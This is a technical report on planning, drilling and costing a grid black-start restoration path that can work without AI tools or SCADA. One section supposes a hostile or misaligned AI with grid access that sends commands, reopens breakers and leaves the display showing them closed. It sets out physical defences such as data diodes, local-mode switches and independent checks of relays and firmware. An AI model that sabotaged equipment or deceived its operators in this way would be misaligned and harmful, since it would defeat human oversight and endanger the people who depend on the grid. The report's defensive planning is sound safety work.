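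Better estimates of demand could help more, since rejecting fewer blocks produces a large gain in NESO's model. AI might contribute by estimating how much rooftop solar each block contains.

### Idaho National Laboratory's concerns

In a white paper, Stewart and colleagues warn that people may lose skills when AI takes over their tasks, and could then struggle when the AI is unavailable or fail to recognise a dangerous decision. This risk is especially relevant to a blackout, which can disable the AI just when operators have to take over. The paper does not measure how much skill is lost. Few operators ever carry out a real black start, so most of their skill comes from exercises, and it would fade if every exercise used the AI.

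The white paper also warns that staff who trust AI may make fewer manual checks and miss hidden faults, and that some AI systems may lack a reliable manual override. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI also identified "growing dependency" as a risk.

Many AI systems could also react in the same way at once. If 1,000 home batteries on a 100 MW island all started charging at 5 kW because they used the same forecast, demand would rise by 5 MW and, with 5% droop, the frequency would settle 0.125 Hz lower. Stewart and colleagues also cite a RAND study which found that decisions can conflict when only some operators have AI. In a restart, NESO and the network companies could work from different recommendations.

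The white paper also considers the risks of going without AI. Manual analysis can be slow in an emergency, and overworked operators are more likely to misread a complex situation. The authors' ratings for three uses are:

| Use | Consequence if the AI fails or someone attacks it | Consequence of going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
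| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements about the grid in general. They offer more support for using AI to find damage than for letting it operate breakers. Fault location could help at the start of a restoration, when crews must find out which lines are safe to energise.

Stewart and colleagues recommend introducing AI gradually. It would first run alongside operators without affecting the grid, then make recommendations for people to approve. It could perform specific functions on its own once it met clear criteria, such as being right 99% of the time in a pilot.

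That threshold would be too low for a black start. Over the 1,560 blocks in NESO's first 24 hours, an AI that was right 99% of the time would make about 16 mistakes. Many of those would be harmless, and people make mistakes too, but one bad step can collapse a small island. Even showing with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct decisions in a row. Real black starts are so rare that nearly all of those decisions would have to come from simulations.

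The white paper also calls for a manual override on every AI system and a smooth return to people or traditional controls if the AI goes offline. In a blackout, this handover could happen without warning. Staff would need an up-to-date record of which breakers are closed and which step comes next, stored where they can read it without the AI.

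## Building and testing a restoration path that needs no AI

An independent restoration path consists of generators, lines, switches, communications and people that can restore supply with no AI system working. A manual override works only if operators know they need it and the equipment still responds to their commands. Whether both conditions hold depends on how the AI has failed, and the restoration path has to cope with three cases.

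| Case | What operators notice | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is absent | The tool stops responding | A manual mode, current records and practice |
| Its advice is wrong | Possibly nothing | A manual mode, plus checks against measurements that the AI did not supply |
| It has access and acts against the operators | Breakers that move without an order, or nothing | Manual operation and independent checks, plus physical limits on access and independently checked settings and firmware |

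The simplest case is losing the AI to a power or communications failure. Operators know at once that it is gone, their measurements are still accurate, and the breakers still respond. Staff with a written plan and an up-to-date record of the network can carry on by hand, though more slowly.

When the advice is wrong, the tool is still running and nothing prompts anyone to switch to manual. It might estimate a demand block at 8 MW when the block will draw 16 MW. If N is the number of steps, e the AI's error rate and d the share of errors that a human checker catches, the number of bad steps that get through is

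N × e × (1 − d)

With 1,560 blocks and a 1% error rate, we would expect about 16 bad steps. A checker who catches 90% of errors reduces that to about 1.6. But if 30% of the errors come from false measurements that also mislead the checker, the checker catches only 63%, and about six bad steps get through.

The check therefore needs a source of information independent of the AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cyber-security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends training staff to compare AI output with other sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

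An AI system that can send commands might also act against the operators, either because an intruder controls it or because its goals conflict with theirs. Selecting "manual" on a control-room screen may then have no effect, since the AI may control the software behind the screen. The AI could reopen a breaker that a crew has just closed and leave the display showing it as closed.

The CISA guidance, which is voluntary, covers the first two cases well. It calls for every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and for owners to set the thresholds at which that happens. It also calls for a person to be involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. It treats hostile action mainly as something people do to or through an AI system, but the physical limits it favours would work whatever the cause.

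### Limits that software cannot remove

An AI tool that only gives advice needs measurements from the control network but doesn't need to send anything back. Engineers can block return traffic with a data diode, whose hardware carries data in only one direction. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) recommends diodes for monitoring and warns against relying on "read only" permissions set in software. A hostile AI behind a diode can influence the grid only through its advice, so operators still have to check that advice.

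Where remote control is necessary, each breaker needs a switch that can block remote commands. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) explains that most breakers ignore SCADA commands once a technician sets them to "local". Crews should test every breaker on the path, because some may still respond. The switch should physically break the circuit that carries the remote command. If it only tells the relay's software to ignore remote commands, altered software could still obey them.

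In local mode, the protection relay can still trip the breaker, as it must during a fault. But a modern relay is a small computer, and a changed setting could make it trip under normal demand or ignore a short circuit. The utility needs an approved paper copy of every setting, and someone other than the person who loaded them should check the relay against it. Because the relay's display could be wrong, crews can also feed a known test current into the relay and see whether it trips when it should.

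Firmware, the permanent software inside a device, is harder to check. An engineer can calculate a fingerprint of the firmware file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the manufacturer's. But they need a trustworthy way to read the file out of the device. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported in *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that grid devices did not yet support this kind of inspection. A team led by the research institute SRI International was designing a physical port for it. If a suspect relay has no such port, replacing it with a sealed spare that engineers checked before storage is safer than trying to clean it during a blackout.

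Mechanical relays and switches have no firmware to alter. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in the United States in December 2019, set up a two-year pilot programme on such equipment. Electrical Contractor lists analogue and nondigital controls, purpose-built controls and physical controls among the technologies for testing. The Senate's bill provided $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, according to ExecutiveGov. The money was for research, and the programme did not require utilities to keep a manual backup. But a mechanical relay keeps no detailed record of the fault that tripped it, so operators have less evidence during a restoration about whether a line is safe to energise.

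### Ukraine's return to manual switching

Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) traces the Act to a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. They disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The companies sent line workers to operate equipment by hand and restored supply within hours. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

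This is good evidence that crews can take over switching when nobody can trust the control system. It is weak evidence about a black start, because the transmission grid was still live and the crews only had to reconnect substations to it. They didn't have to start generators or balance an island.

### The Plum Island exercises

Seven DARPA exercises, the last in October 2020, came closer to testing a full restart. Defense One (2018) reports that the first two took place in laboratories. The others were on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, where engineers built a small grid separate from the island's own supply.

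In the November 2018 exercise, participants had to restart a 13,200-volt network after an imagined month-long outage that had drained the batteries at power stations and substations. Two mock utilities had to build a cranking path while a team of researchers played the attackers. One utility also had orders to keep a derelict laboratory, Building 257, supplied no matter what. Sobczak (2018) reports in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* that this utility assumed it could not trust its computers and sent workers to flip switches, which restored power to the building and its substation.

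Restoring the rest was harder. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that the teams had synchronised the two utilities' grids but were struggling to keep them stable. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and an engineer walked between substations in the rain to check sensor readings. Researchers sometimes mistook normal activity for an attack. On the final day, an attack tripped all seven substations, and more than 100 experts had to start again from nothing (Newman, 2018).

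By the last exercise, the network had three mock utilities, and staff from power companies and the National Guard were operating the tools themselves. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the US Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse to train utility teams.

The exercises showed how a compromised control system slows a restart, but they did not test a restart without AI. Some of the tools, including GridState, used machine learning. GridState checks whether there is voltage beyond a breaker and alerts the operator when a command looks suspicious. According to T&D World's article, GridState had given an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise up to then, but the article's author was chief scientist of the association that developed the tool. DARPA's account gives no restoration times or comparison with a team working without the tools.

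### An audit of one cranking path

FERC (2017), working with NERC, asked eight American organisations how they would restore the grid without SCADA or an energy management system, the control-room software that analyses SCADA data. All eight said they could carry out their plans, but more slowly. FERC had looked for competent volunteers, and most had not covered the loss of SCADA in their restoration training. Their answers are therefore informed opinion from some of the better-prepared utilities.

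A utility can get firmer evidence by auditing each path in the order crews would use it. One hypothetical path starts at a 30 MW hydroelectric station and follows a 132,000-volt line for 60 km, through a substation near a town, to a 200 MW gas turbine station that needs 4 MW to start. The endurance figures are assumptions, except for the eight-hour substation battery, which FERC found to be typical.

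| Step | Hidden dependence | Fallback | Endurance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | The turbine controller checks passwords with a distant server | Local panel and local password; battery and diesel starter | Three start attempts; diesel for 72 hours | Unplug every outside cable, restart the controllers, then start the turbine |
| Measuring | Control-room displays need SCADA | Panel meters, portable voltage detector, paper checklist | 8 hours for powered meters; weeks for portable ones with spare batteries | Compare each panel reading with a portable instrument |
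| Switching | A motor recharges the breaker's spring | Local switch and hand crank | 8 hours for the trip circuit, longer if crews cut other demand | Open, close and open each breaker with the charger off |
| Talking | The radio mast has its own battery | Generator at the mast, then satellite telephones | 72 hours without refuelling | Run an hour of realistic traffic with public networks off |
| Deciding | The network model is on a central server | Paper plan, wall diagram, studies stored on a laptop | As long as the network matches the plan | Run the plan with one line out of service |
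| People | Mobile phones are the only way to call staff in | Staff who live nearby report without a call | 12-hour shifts; about a week with two crews | Call out staff without warning |

### Starting and measuring

FERC's participants said that their black-start generators do not need SCADA. A hidden dependence on an ordinary computer service is more likely. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* lists several services that control systems may get from an office network, including password directories, address look-up and time signals. A controller may run for weeks on a stored login and fail only when someone restarts it, so the test has to include a restart.

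Built-in AI can create the same problem. The CISA guidance notes that some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection. It advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without that connection, and to secure the right to switch the AI features off. The utility also needs an inventory of all these features so that staff can plan for losing them.

If the first generator's controller fails anyway, FERC's participants would have another generator hold the frequency or begin from another island. The imagined path starts with only one source, so its plan should name a second source outside the path.

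Once the generator is running, its operators can read the frequency on their own panel and report it by telephone. Voltage readings have to come from people at each substation. Substation meters generally show amperes, whereas control rooms work in megawatts, so staff need a conversion table. On the 132,000-volt line, a reading of 50 amperes means

S = √3 × V × I = 1.73 × 132,000 × 50 ≈ 11.4 MVA

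Operators can also catch a false reading by adding up the loads. The generator's output must equal the total power the substations draw, plus small losses. If the dam delivers 9 MW while the town takes 5 MW and the gas station 2 MW, nearly 2 MW is unaccounted for. Either a meter is wrong or somebody has connected customers without recording it, and the operator should stop adding demand until a crew finds out which.

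### Switching by hand

A typical high-voltage breaker stores energy in a spring, and many have a hand crank for recharging it. The breaker still needs a battery to power the relay and the trip circuit. If the battery were dead, a faulty line would stay connected until the generator shut down, so crews should not energise a line whose protection has no power.

How long the battery lasts depends on how quickly somebody arrives to switch off equipment that the restart does not need. If the battery holds E kilowatt-hours, normal demand is P₁, reduced demand is P₂ and the crew arrives after tₐ hours, it lasts for

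t = tₐ + (E − P₁ × tₐ) / P₂

An 8 kWh battery supplying 1 kW lasts eight hours. A crew that arrives after three hours and cuts demand to 250 watts extends this to 23 hours, but one that arrives after seven hours extends it only to 11. One of FERC's participants has set routes for these visits, starting from base substations that it staffs around the clock. Some utilities have installed permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths, so the crew's arrival time matters much less.

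Where a hostile system might still be sending commands, the crew first sets the breakers to local control. This also protects the crew from someone else closing a breaker remotely. The control room can then no longer open those breakers in an emergency, so somebody has to stay at each substation while the island is fragile.

### Talking without the public network

Manual switching replaces data links with conversation. If n is the number of switching steps an hour, c the number of calls per step and m the length of each call in minutes, the average number of lines in use is

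A = n × c × m / 60

Britain's 12 local plans would produce 72 switching steps an hour. If each step needed three two-minute calls, an average of 7.2 phone lines would be busy, each occupying someone in a control room. If 40 substations also reported their voltage every 15 minutes in one-minute calls, that would add 2.7 lines. Calls come in bursts, so the control rooms would need well over ten lines and people to answer them. If each plan proceeded at only one block an hour, the switching calls would occupy an average of 1.2 lines.

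Most of FERC's participants own the radio systems that link their control rooms to field crews, and all eight have satellite phones or similar equipment. They worried that satellite networks would be congested in an emergency and noted that the delay on satellite calls makes conversation harder. Agreeing on an order for trying these systems, such as landline, then radio, then satellite, prevents two people from trying to reach each other on different ones. Some utilities store important numbers in their satellite phones.

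Private networks also depend on backup power at the mast, the exchange and the control room, and the link fails when any one of them loses power. The loss of voice links in the Iberian blackout led to a recommendation of 24 hours of backup power, and Britain requires 72. A path that has to work for weeks also needs generators and fuel deliveries at the masts.

### Deciding from paper

FERC's participants mark up printed diagrams of the network as crews report each step. Some appoint "pinners", who use coloured pins to show the state of each line and breaker. Most use a spreadsheet to track how much spare generation each island has, and FERC suggests keeping a laminated copy in case the computers fail. These methods need no AI and work well as long as the network matches the plan.

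Restoration without SCADA or an energy management system works less well when crews have to depart from the plan. DARPA warns that engineers without those systems could spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid from incomplete data. FERC's participants were more confident, but they were describing routes they had already studied. Their engineers keep those studies on separate computers and update them with readings from the field. FERC found that this method becomes less practical as islands join and the network becomes more complex.

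Some participants would respond by keeping the islands separate for longer, which limits the damage if one collapses and contains an intruder who may still be in the system. DARPA also funded SUGAR, a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University that can model a grid within minutes on an ordinary laptop. A restoration path without AI could use SUGAR because it is power-flow software rather than AI.

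The plan should include alternatives for the most likely failures. For the imagined path, engineers could prepare one for losing the town substation and another for losing half the generator's output. They should keep printed copies of both at every site. Field crews at one of FERC's participants already carry the procedures in their vehicles.

### Enough people, with authority to act

At one of FERC's participants, black-start staff start the generator on their own if they cannot reach the control room promptly. They bring it up to speed but connect nothing until the transmission operator tells them to. This saves time at little risk. But if they never reach the control room, the generator will run indefinitely without supplying anyone.

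A written conditional authority could fill that gap. It might allow the crew at the dam to energise the line to the town if they have had no contact for two hours, the line's voltage is zero, and staff at both ends confirm that nobody is working on it. The crew should not connect to another live island until they can talk to the people running it. The authority must name the roles that can use it, because the usual manager may be unreachable.

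Staffing is a matter of arithmetic. Two people at each of the path's three substations fill six posts around the clock, and the number of people needed is

people = posts × 168 / hours each person works per week

On 12-hour shifts with no days off, this comes to 12 people. If only 70% of the people on the list can reach their posts, the list needs at least 18 names. FERC's participants expected traffic to delay crews, and one participant has arranged for helicopters. Utilities can also train line and construction workers to read meters, which frees qualified switching staff to move to the next substation.

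### When the outage lasts weeks

The Plum Island scenario of a month without power is more severe than the 72 hours Britain plans for, but governments now ask operators to prepare for something similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) calls on them to be able to isolate vital control systems from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The United States began its own CI Fortify initiative in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators are told to plan for weeks to months of isolation and to assume that telecommunications and suppliers are unreliable and that intruders may already have some access. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the initiative is not binding regulation.

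In a blackout lasting weeks, the generators and fuel that recharge the batteries matter more than the batteries themselves. Suppose that small generators at the three substations and the radio mast each burn a litre of diesel an hour, and that the control room's generator burns 28 litres an hour. Together they need about 770 litres a day, or about 10,700 litres over two weeks, which is roughly a third of a road tanker.

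The amount of diesel needed is manageable, but it may be hard to deliver. One of FERC's participants noted that the pumps that fill the delivery trucks need electricity, and so may the doors of the garages that house them. A priority contract with a fuel supplier does not solve either problem. The utility can test for both problems by asking the supplier to fill and dispatch a truck with the depot's mains supply switched off. Stored diesel also deteriorates, so somebody has to test and replace it.

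Twelve people could cover the six posts around the clock in 12-hour shifts, but nobody can work those shifts every day for a month. Limiting each person to 48 hours a week raises the number needed to 21. FERC found that substations generally have too little food and water and too few toilets for long stays, and that nearby hotels may have no power. Some utilities concluded from training exercises that crews might need security escorts.

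The control system develops faults of its own after a few weeks. Clocks drift, passwords expire, and some software stops when it cannot confirm its licence. Replacing a failed relay requires a spare in stock and a settings file that someone can load without the supplier's help. A 72-hour test would reveal few of these faults. Engineers can look for them by setting the clocks on spare equipment forward three months and seeing what stops working.

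### A minimum service to restore first

The objection that manual work cannot scale is largely correct for Britain's national target. At one block an hour, the 264 blocks connected in the first day would have to average 102 MW each. Adding staff would help, but it would also make communication and decision-making harder.

A manual path can aim for much less. If essential services nationwide used 5% of demand, or 2,250 MW, the same 264 blocks would average 8.5 MW, which a 100 MW generator with a fast governor could pick up. Each of the 12 local plans would have to supply about 190 MW, so most would need to start a second power station, and should do so early in the sequence.

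This estimate assumes that crews can connect essential customers without connecting everyone else on the same line. If essential services make up only a third of the demand in each block, the blocks would have to average 26 MW, and an island would need perhaps 200 to 300 MW of generators running before it could safely connect one. Utilities can raise this share in advance by giving a waterworks or hospital its own line, or by installing switches that separate it from its neighbours.

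CI Fortify asks operators to identify their critical customers and set targets for serving them. The order of restoration should depend partly on how long each site can manage without grid power. On the imagined path, the gas turbine station comes first because it needs 4 MW to start and can then supply 200 MW. A waterworks with 12 hours of stored water would come before a hospital with three days of diesel, even though the hospital matters more to its patients hour by hour. The fuel depot would also come early, because the hospital, the radio mast and the substations all depend on it.

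Restoring only essential services, which make up 5% of demand, would leave most homes without power, but it would keep water and telephones working and give engineers time to repair or replace the control systems needed for a faster restoration. AI and ordinary automation could help restore the remaining 95% once operators had reason to trust them.

### The acceptance drill

NESO's recent exercises showed that rehearsing the whole process with network owners is useful. An acceptance drill for the imagined path would go further by using real equipment. The utility would first supply the town by another route and connect load banks in place of the town, as engineers did at Redhouse. It would then isolate the path from the main grid and let it lose power.

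Before the drill begins, engineers disconnect every AI tool, cloud service and public telecommunications link. Participants hand in their mobile phones. A safety observer at each site keeps a separate telephone for emergencies and may stop the drill at any time, but may not help with the restoration. The drill uses whichever staff are available that day, because a hand-picked crew would show only what the best people can do.

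The organisers should include all three failure cases. To simulate an absent AI, they let an advisory tool run at the start and switch it off halfway through a step. To simulate wrong advice, they give the control room a plausible recommendation that would overload the generator. To simulate an AI that acts against the operators, a test team sends remote commands to breakers that crews have set to local. The team also alters one relay setting beforehand, on a line that a second, unaltered relay also protects. The crews know that such faults are possible, but not where or when they will occur.

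| What to measure | Standard for the imagined path | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help | No use of a disconnected service | Any use, even to check a password or find a telephone number |
| Staffing | Authorised people at every post within 3 hours | An empty post, or switching by someone without authority |
| Isolation | No breaker in local mode responds to a remote command | Any breaker moves |
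| Records | The wall diagram matches the real breaker positions | A crew carries out a step based on a wrong position |
| Errors caught | Staff find the bad advice before acting and the altered setting before energising the line | Staff follow the advice or energise the line with the wrong setting |
| Stability | Frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, with voltage inside equipment limits | The island collapses and the crew cannot rebuild it from stored energy |
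| Time | Power reaches the gas turbine station within 5 hours | Batteries leave no time for a second attempt |
| Minimum service | Load banks representing every essential site run for 24 hours | Any of them loses supply for longer than the real site could tolerate |

The five-hour limit follows from the batteries. If they last T_b hours, crews need tₐ hours to arrive and each attempt takes tᵣ hours, the number of attempts they can make is the whole number in

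(T_b − tₐ) / tᵣ

Eight-hour batteries allow two restoration attempts if the journey takes three hours and each attempt takes two. If the batteries have aged to 80% of their capacity, they allow only one. A path that allows only one attempt should not pass the test, because first attempts failed in much of Spain and in South Australia.

Even a successful drill proves only a little about reliability. After n successes in a row, the highest failure rate that the results cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

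1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every full drill succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure is 45% after five drills and 26% after ten. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, or 59 years of annual drills. Crews can test the parts much more often, for instance by running the radio network on its batteries every month. These tests would find most worn-out equipment, while the full drill can reveal faults that appear only when everything has to work together.

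A drill result is also no longer valid once the equipment changes. A software update can add a call to a distant server, and a replacement relay may accept remote commands that the old one ignored. After each such change, the utility should repeat the relevant part of the drill and treat the path as unproven until it passes.

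## What an independent path costs

A drill like this costs money, as do the people, radios and switches it tests. Grid operators already pay for part of an independent path through their black-start contracts. Independence from AI adds further costs, but there is much less evidence about them.

### What grids already pay

Most of the money goes to the owners of black-start units for keeping them ready. AEMO paid A$42.7 million for 11 such services in the year to June 2025, according to its *Non Market Ancillary Services (NMAS) report 2024-25* (2025). About 96% of that was for availability and the rest for tests. The contracts also set a fee for use in a real blackout, but none occurred that year.

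Black start service in PJM cost US$51 million in 2025, down from US$74 million in 2024, according to the *2025 annual state of the market report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor. PJM serves 67 million people (E&E News, *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*, 2026), so the service cost about 76 US cents per person in 2025.

The table compares these payments with how much electricity each grid's customers use. Average demand for the Australian regions comes from the AEMC's *System Restart Standard* (2025), a draft ruling by the commission that writes Australia's electricity rules.

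| Grid | Yearly payment | Payment per MWh of demand |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | US$51 million | US$0.06 |
| Queensland | A$9.4 million | A$0.15 |
| New South Wales | A$12.9 million | A$0.18 |
| Victoria | A$8.7 million | A$0.18 |
| South Australia | A$4.3 million | A$0.29 |
| Tasmania | A$7.4 million | A$0.70 |

Small grids pay more per unit of electricity because even the smallest needs more than one starting unit. Tasmania and New South Wales both pay for two, but Tasmania has about a seventh of New South Wales's demand.

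AEMC's final ruling, *Review of the System Restart Standard* (2025), puts the cost at about A$1.70 per customer a year. That figure may include only half the cost, since the rules charge the other half to generators. The full A$42.7 million, divided among roughly 11 million customers, is nearly A$4 each.

Prices can change sharply from one contract to the next. Queensland's bill rose from A$2.9 million to A$9.4 million when new contracts began in July 2024. In South Australia, AEMO expects the cost to fall to A$3.4 million in 2025–26, which it attributes to competition between local stations.

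### Britain's 72-hour claims

In Britain, NESO has contracts to pay the stations that start first, and a separate scheme reimburses other generators for meeting the 72-hour requirement. The scheme spreads its cost among the companies that use the transmission grid. Owners could claim in September 2024 and September 2025, and can claim for the last time in December 2026. They can also send NESO their plans before spending anything.

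NESO's January 2026 draft gives no total for the claims. The requirement applies to about 72 GW of generating capacity, so every £1 per kilowatt that owners claim would add a one-off £72 million to the bill. NESO thinks it very unlikely that high costs will keep the industry from meeting the national standard, partly because it can help owners obtain exemptions where the work would be prohibitively expensive. The final total may therefore leave out some of the stations where the work would cost most.

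The price of restoration contracts may also become harder to identify. In 2025 NESO opened a single tender for restoration, voltage control and stability services, which will start in late 2029. A station paid for all three can probably offer restoration more cheaply, but nobody outside the deal will know exactly how much of the payment is for restoration.

### What a microgrid costs to build

In 2018 NLR surveyed microgrids in the United States. Average costs ranged from about US$2,100 per kilowatt for community microgrids to US$4,000 for commercial ones. Batteries have become much cheaper since then, so those averages are a poor guide to current costs.

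The example below instead adds up the cost of the parts of a microgrid that supplies 500 kW on average and 1,000 kW at peak. The prices are assumptions: £300 per kWh for an installed battery with its inverter, £500 per kW for a diesel generator, and £1 million for the boundary switch, relays, grounding transformer, controller and engineering. The battery sizes allow for losses, aging and a reserve, as in the Redwood calculation, and assume the batteries start fully charged.

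| Design | Total cost | Cost per kW of peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable generators already on site | £1.0 million | £1,000 |
| New diesel generator and four-hour battery | £2.4 million | £2,400 |
| 24-hour battery, no generator | £6.3 million | £6,300 |

The cost depends mainly on how long the microgrid has to run without fuel, and then on how much usable equipment the site already has. Costs per kilowatt are hard to compare across projects because some projects divide the cost by equipment capacity and others by customers' demand. Redwood's battery is rated at seven times its circuit's peak demand, so its cost per kilowatt is seven times higher when calculated by demand than by capacity.

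To compare a building cost C with yearly benefits, engineers convert it to an equal payment each year:

yearly cost = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With an interest rate r of 5% and a life n of 15 years, the annual cost is 9.6% of the building cost. For the design with a diesel generator, that would be about £230,000 a year before fuel and upkeep.

The benefit depends on the value of lost load, an estimate of what each unit of undelivered electricity costs customers. At £10,000 per MWh, an hour of supply to this microgrid's customers is worth £5,000, so the microgrid would have to prevent about 46 hours of outages a year to pay for itself. Redwood, which has had an earthquake and several storms, ran alone for an average of about 23 hours a year. Most microgrids therefore need a second source of income, such as trading electricity, or customers like hospitals, for whom an outage costs far more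 than average.

### A budget for one region

The accounts from PJM, Australia and Britain do not include a price for independence from AI, so the budget below is an illustration in which every price is assumed. It covers a region of average size for Britain, with about four million customers, one control room and 40 substations on its restoration paths. It excludes black-start contracts, which the region needs anyway.

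| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff kept in practice | 200 people train for five days at £500 a day, plus four full-time planners at £100,000 | £0.90 million |
| Private communications | £4 million of radios, links and backup power, plus 5% upkeep | £0.59 million |
| Manual switchgear and site generators | £3 million across 40 substations, plus 5% upkeep | £0.44 million |
| Separate software checks | Four engineers at £100,000, independent of the AI's supplier | £0.40 million |
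| Drills | One full drill at £600,000 and smaller tests at £200,000 | £0.80 million |
| Total | | £3.1 million |

NESO's *Value for Money and Cost Monitoring Framework* gives some evidence of how much the communications would cost. Removing upgrades to operational telecoms and telephones from the restoration-tool project lowered the project's spending by £16.6 million over two years, or about £2.4 million for each of Britain's seven regions. This excludes radios for field crews.

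Much of the £3.1 million would also protect the region against a cyberattack or the loss of SCADA. For a region that can already restart by hand, independence from AI might add only about £0.9 million a year: the software checks, a third of the staff costs and a quarter of the drill costs. A region that has not maintained its manual skills and equipment would have to pay the full amount.

The cost of drills is the least certain. In an international survey that AEMC cites, only the Texan and Danish operators routinely tested the network beyond the first station. Other operators struggled to take the necessary lines out of service. AEMO says one faulty piece of equipment can delay a test by a year because so few days are suitable.

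Generators also lose income while they take part in drills. If a 200 MW gas station normally earns £30 per MWh after fuel costs, a 24-hour drill that keeps it out of the market costs its owner £144,000. Australian rules compensate participants for direct costs but not for lost sales, and Hydro Tasmania argues that some generators should be compensated for both.

Slower restoration is also a cost, though it does not appear in any budget. Suppose AI would restore an average of 3,000 MW one hour sooner. With a yearly blackout risk of 1 in 100 and a value of lost load of £10,000 per MWh, doing without AI would cost customers an expected £300,000 a year. A region can avoid this by using AI when it works and keeping the manual path as a fallback.

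### The break-even sum

The most that a region should spend each year on an independent path is

C_max = p × P × h × V

Here p is the yearly chance that the region needs the path, P is the power the path restores, h is how many hours earlier it restores that power, and V is the value of lost load.

Suppose that p is 1 in 100 and that the path restores 600 MW, roughly a tenth of an average British region's demand, 12 hours earlier than any other method. At £10,000 per MWh, the limit is

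0.01 × 600 × 12 × 10,000 = £720,000 a year

If the path restores the same supply 30 days earlier, the limit rises to £43.2 million. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Limit if supply returns 12 hours earlier | Limit if supply returns 30 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0.72 million | £43 million |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 20 | £3.6 million | £216 million |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | £0.07 million | £4.3 million |
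| 300 MW restored | £0.36 million | £22 million |
| Value of lost load of £18,000 per MWh | £1.3 million | £78 million |
| Path works only 55% of the time | £0.40 million | £24 million |

The higher value of lost load is close to the top of the Australian range. At 50 pence to the Australian dollar, AEMC's regional values run from about £9,500 per MWh in Tasmania to £17,900 in Victoria. The 55% success rate is the lowest still plausible after five successful drills in a row.

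The yearly chance of needing an independent path is the hardest input to estimate. AEMC puts the risk of a regional blackout at between 2.6% and 5.5% a year, using figures from 2016. But an independent path helps only if the usual restart method also fails, for example because the AI or the software around it is down or can't be trusted. If that happened in one blackout out of five, the chance would be between 0.5% and 1.1% a year. One in five is a guess, since no large grid has yet had a blackout while depending on AI to restart.

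With a chance of 1 in 100, each hour gained is worth £60,000 a year. The smaller budget of £0.9 million would pay for itself if the path restored supply at least 15 hours earlier, and the full £3.1 million would do so at 52 hours. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, those figures become about six days and 22 days. An independent path is therefore poor value for shortening a one-day blackout, but it can be good value as insurance against one that would last for weeks.

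### How Australia did the sum

AEMC used a more detailed version of this sum to decide how many black-start units each region needs. If each unit works with probability R and the units fail independently, the n-th unit is worth

p × L × R × (1 − R)^(n−1)

where L is the loss that customers avoid if at least one unit works.

A rough calculation for South Australia uses AEMC's inputs: average demand of 1,682 MW, a value of lost load of A$33,320 per MWh, a 5.45% yearly chance of a blackout, and units that work 80% of the time. AEMC considered cases where the failure of every unit would delay the restart by 10 or 36 hours.

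| | 10-hour delay | 36-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without any unit | A$31 million | A$110 million |
| Value of the second unit | A$4.9 million | A$17.6 million |
| Value of the third unit | A$1.0 million | A$3.5 million |
| Value of a fourth unit | A$0.2 million | A$0.7 million |

A restart unit in South Australia costs about A$2.3 million a year. A second unit is worth buying whether a failed restart would leave the state dark for ten hours or much longer, but a third is worth buying only if the blackout would last much longer. The Australian Energy Market Commission's full analysis also found that up to three units could be worth their cost.

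AEMC estimates that an ideal restoration is worth A$646 million a year across eastern Australia, with a range of A$80 million to A$1.6 billion. The central estimates for the five regions in its draft add up to A$716 million. Even the lowest figure exceeds the A$44 million that AEMO expects to spend, so the case for paying for black start does not depend on precise inputs. The case for an extra unit or an AI-free path depends on them much more.

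Extra units add less reliability than the formula suggests if a shared fault can stop them all. From July 2027, Australia's standard will require AEMO to consider "systemic risks" when it judges how reliable a group of units is. Powerlink, Queensland's transmission company, proposed the change and gave cyberattacks, shared control platforms, communication failures and strikes as examples. The standard does not mention AI, but an AI system that controlled several starting stations would be the same kind of risk.

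Britain's government also based its restoration standard on a cost-benefit analysis, but BEIS's *Introducing a new ‘Electricity System Restoration Standard’* (2021) does not include the figures.

### Why a constant value of lost load fails

A constant value per MWh works fairly well for a blackout that lasts hours. The South Australian blackout of 2016 cost A$367 million, according to AEMC. Judging by the restoration times, customers went without roughly 9,400 MWh by midnight, so the cost was about A$39,000 per MWh. AEMC uses a fairly close value of A$33,320, although adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

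In longer outages, costs rise in steps. AER's *Value of Network Resilience 2024* limits the regulator's standard values to outages of up to 12 hours. Through interviews and surveys, the regulator found that customers typically lose the food in their fridges and freezers after 12 to 36 hours. Some then pay for a generator, and homes with septic tanks face another cost when the tanks fill up.

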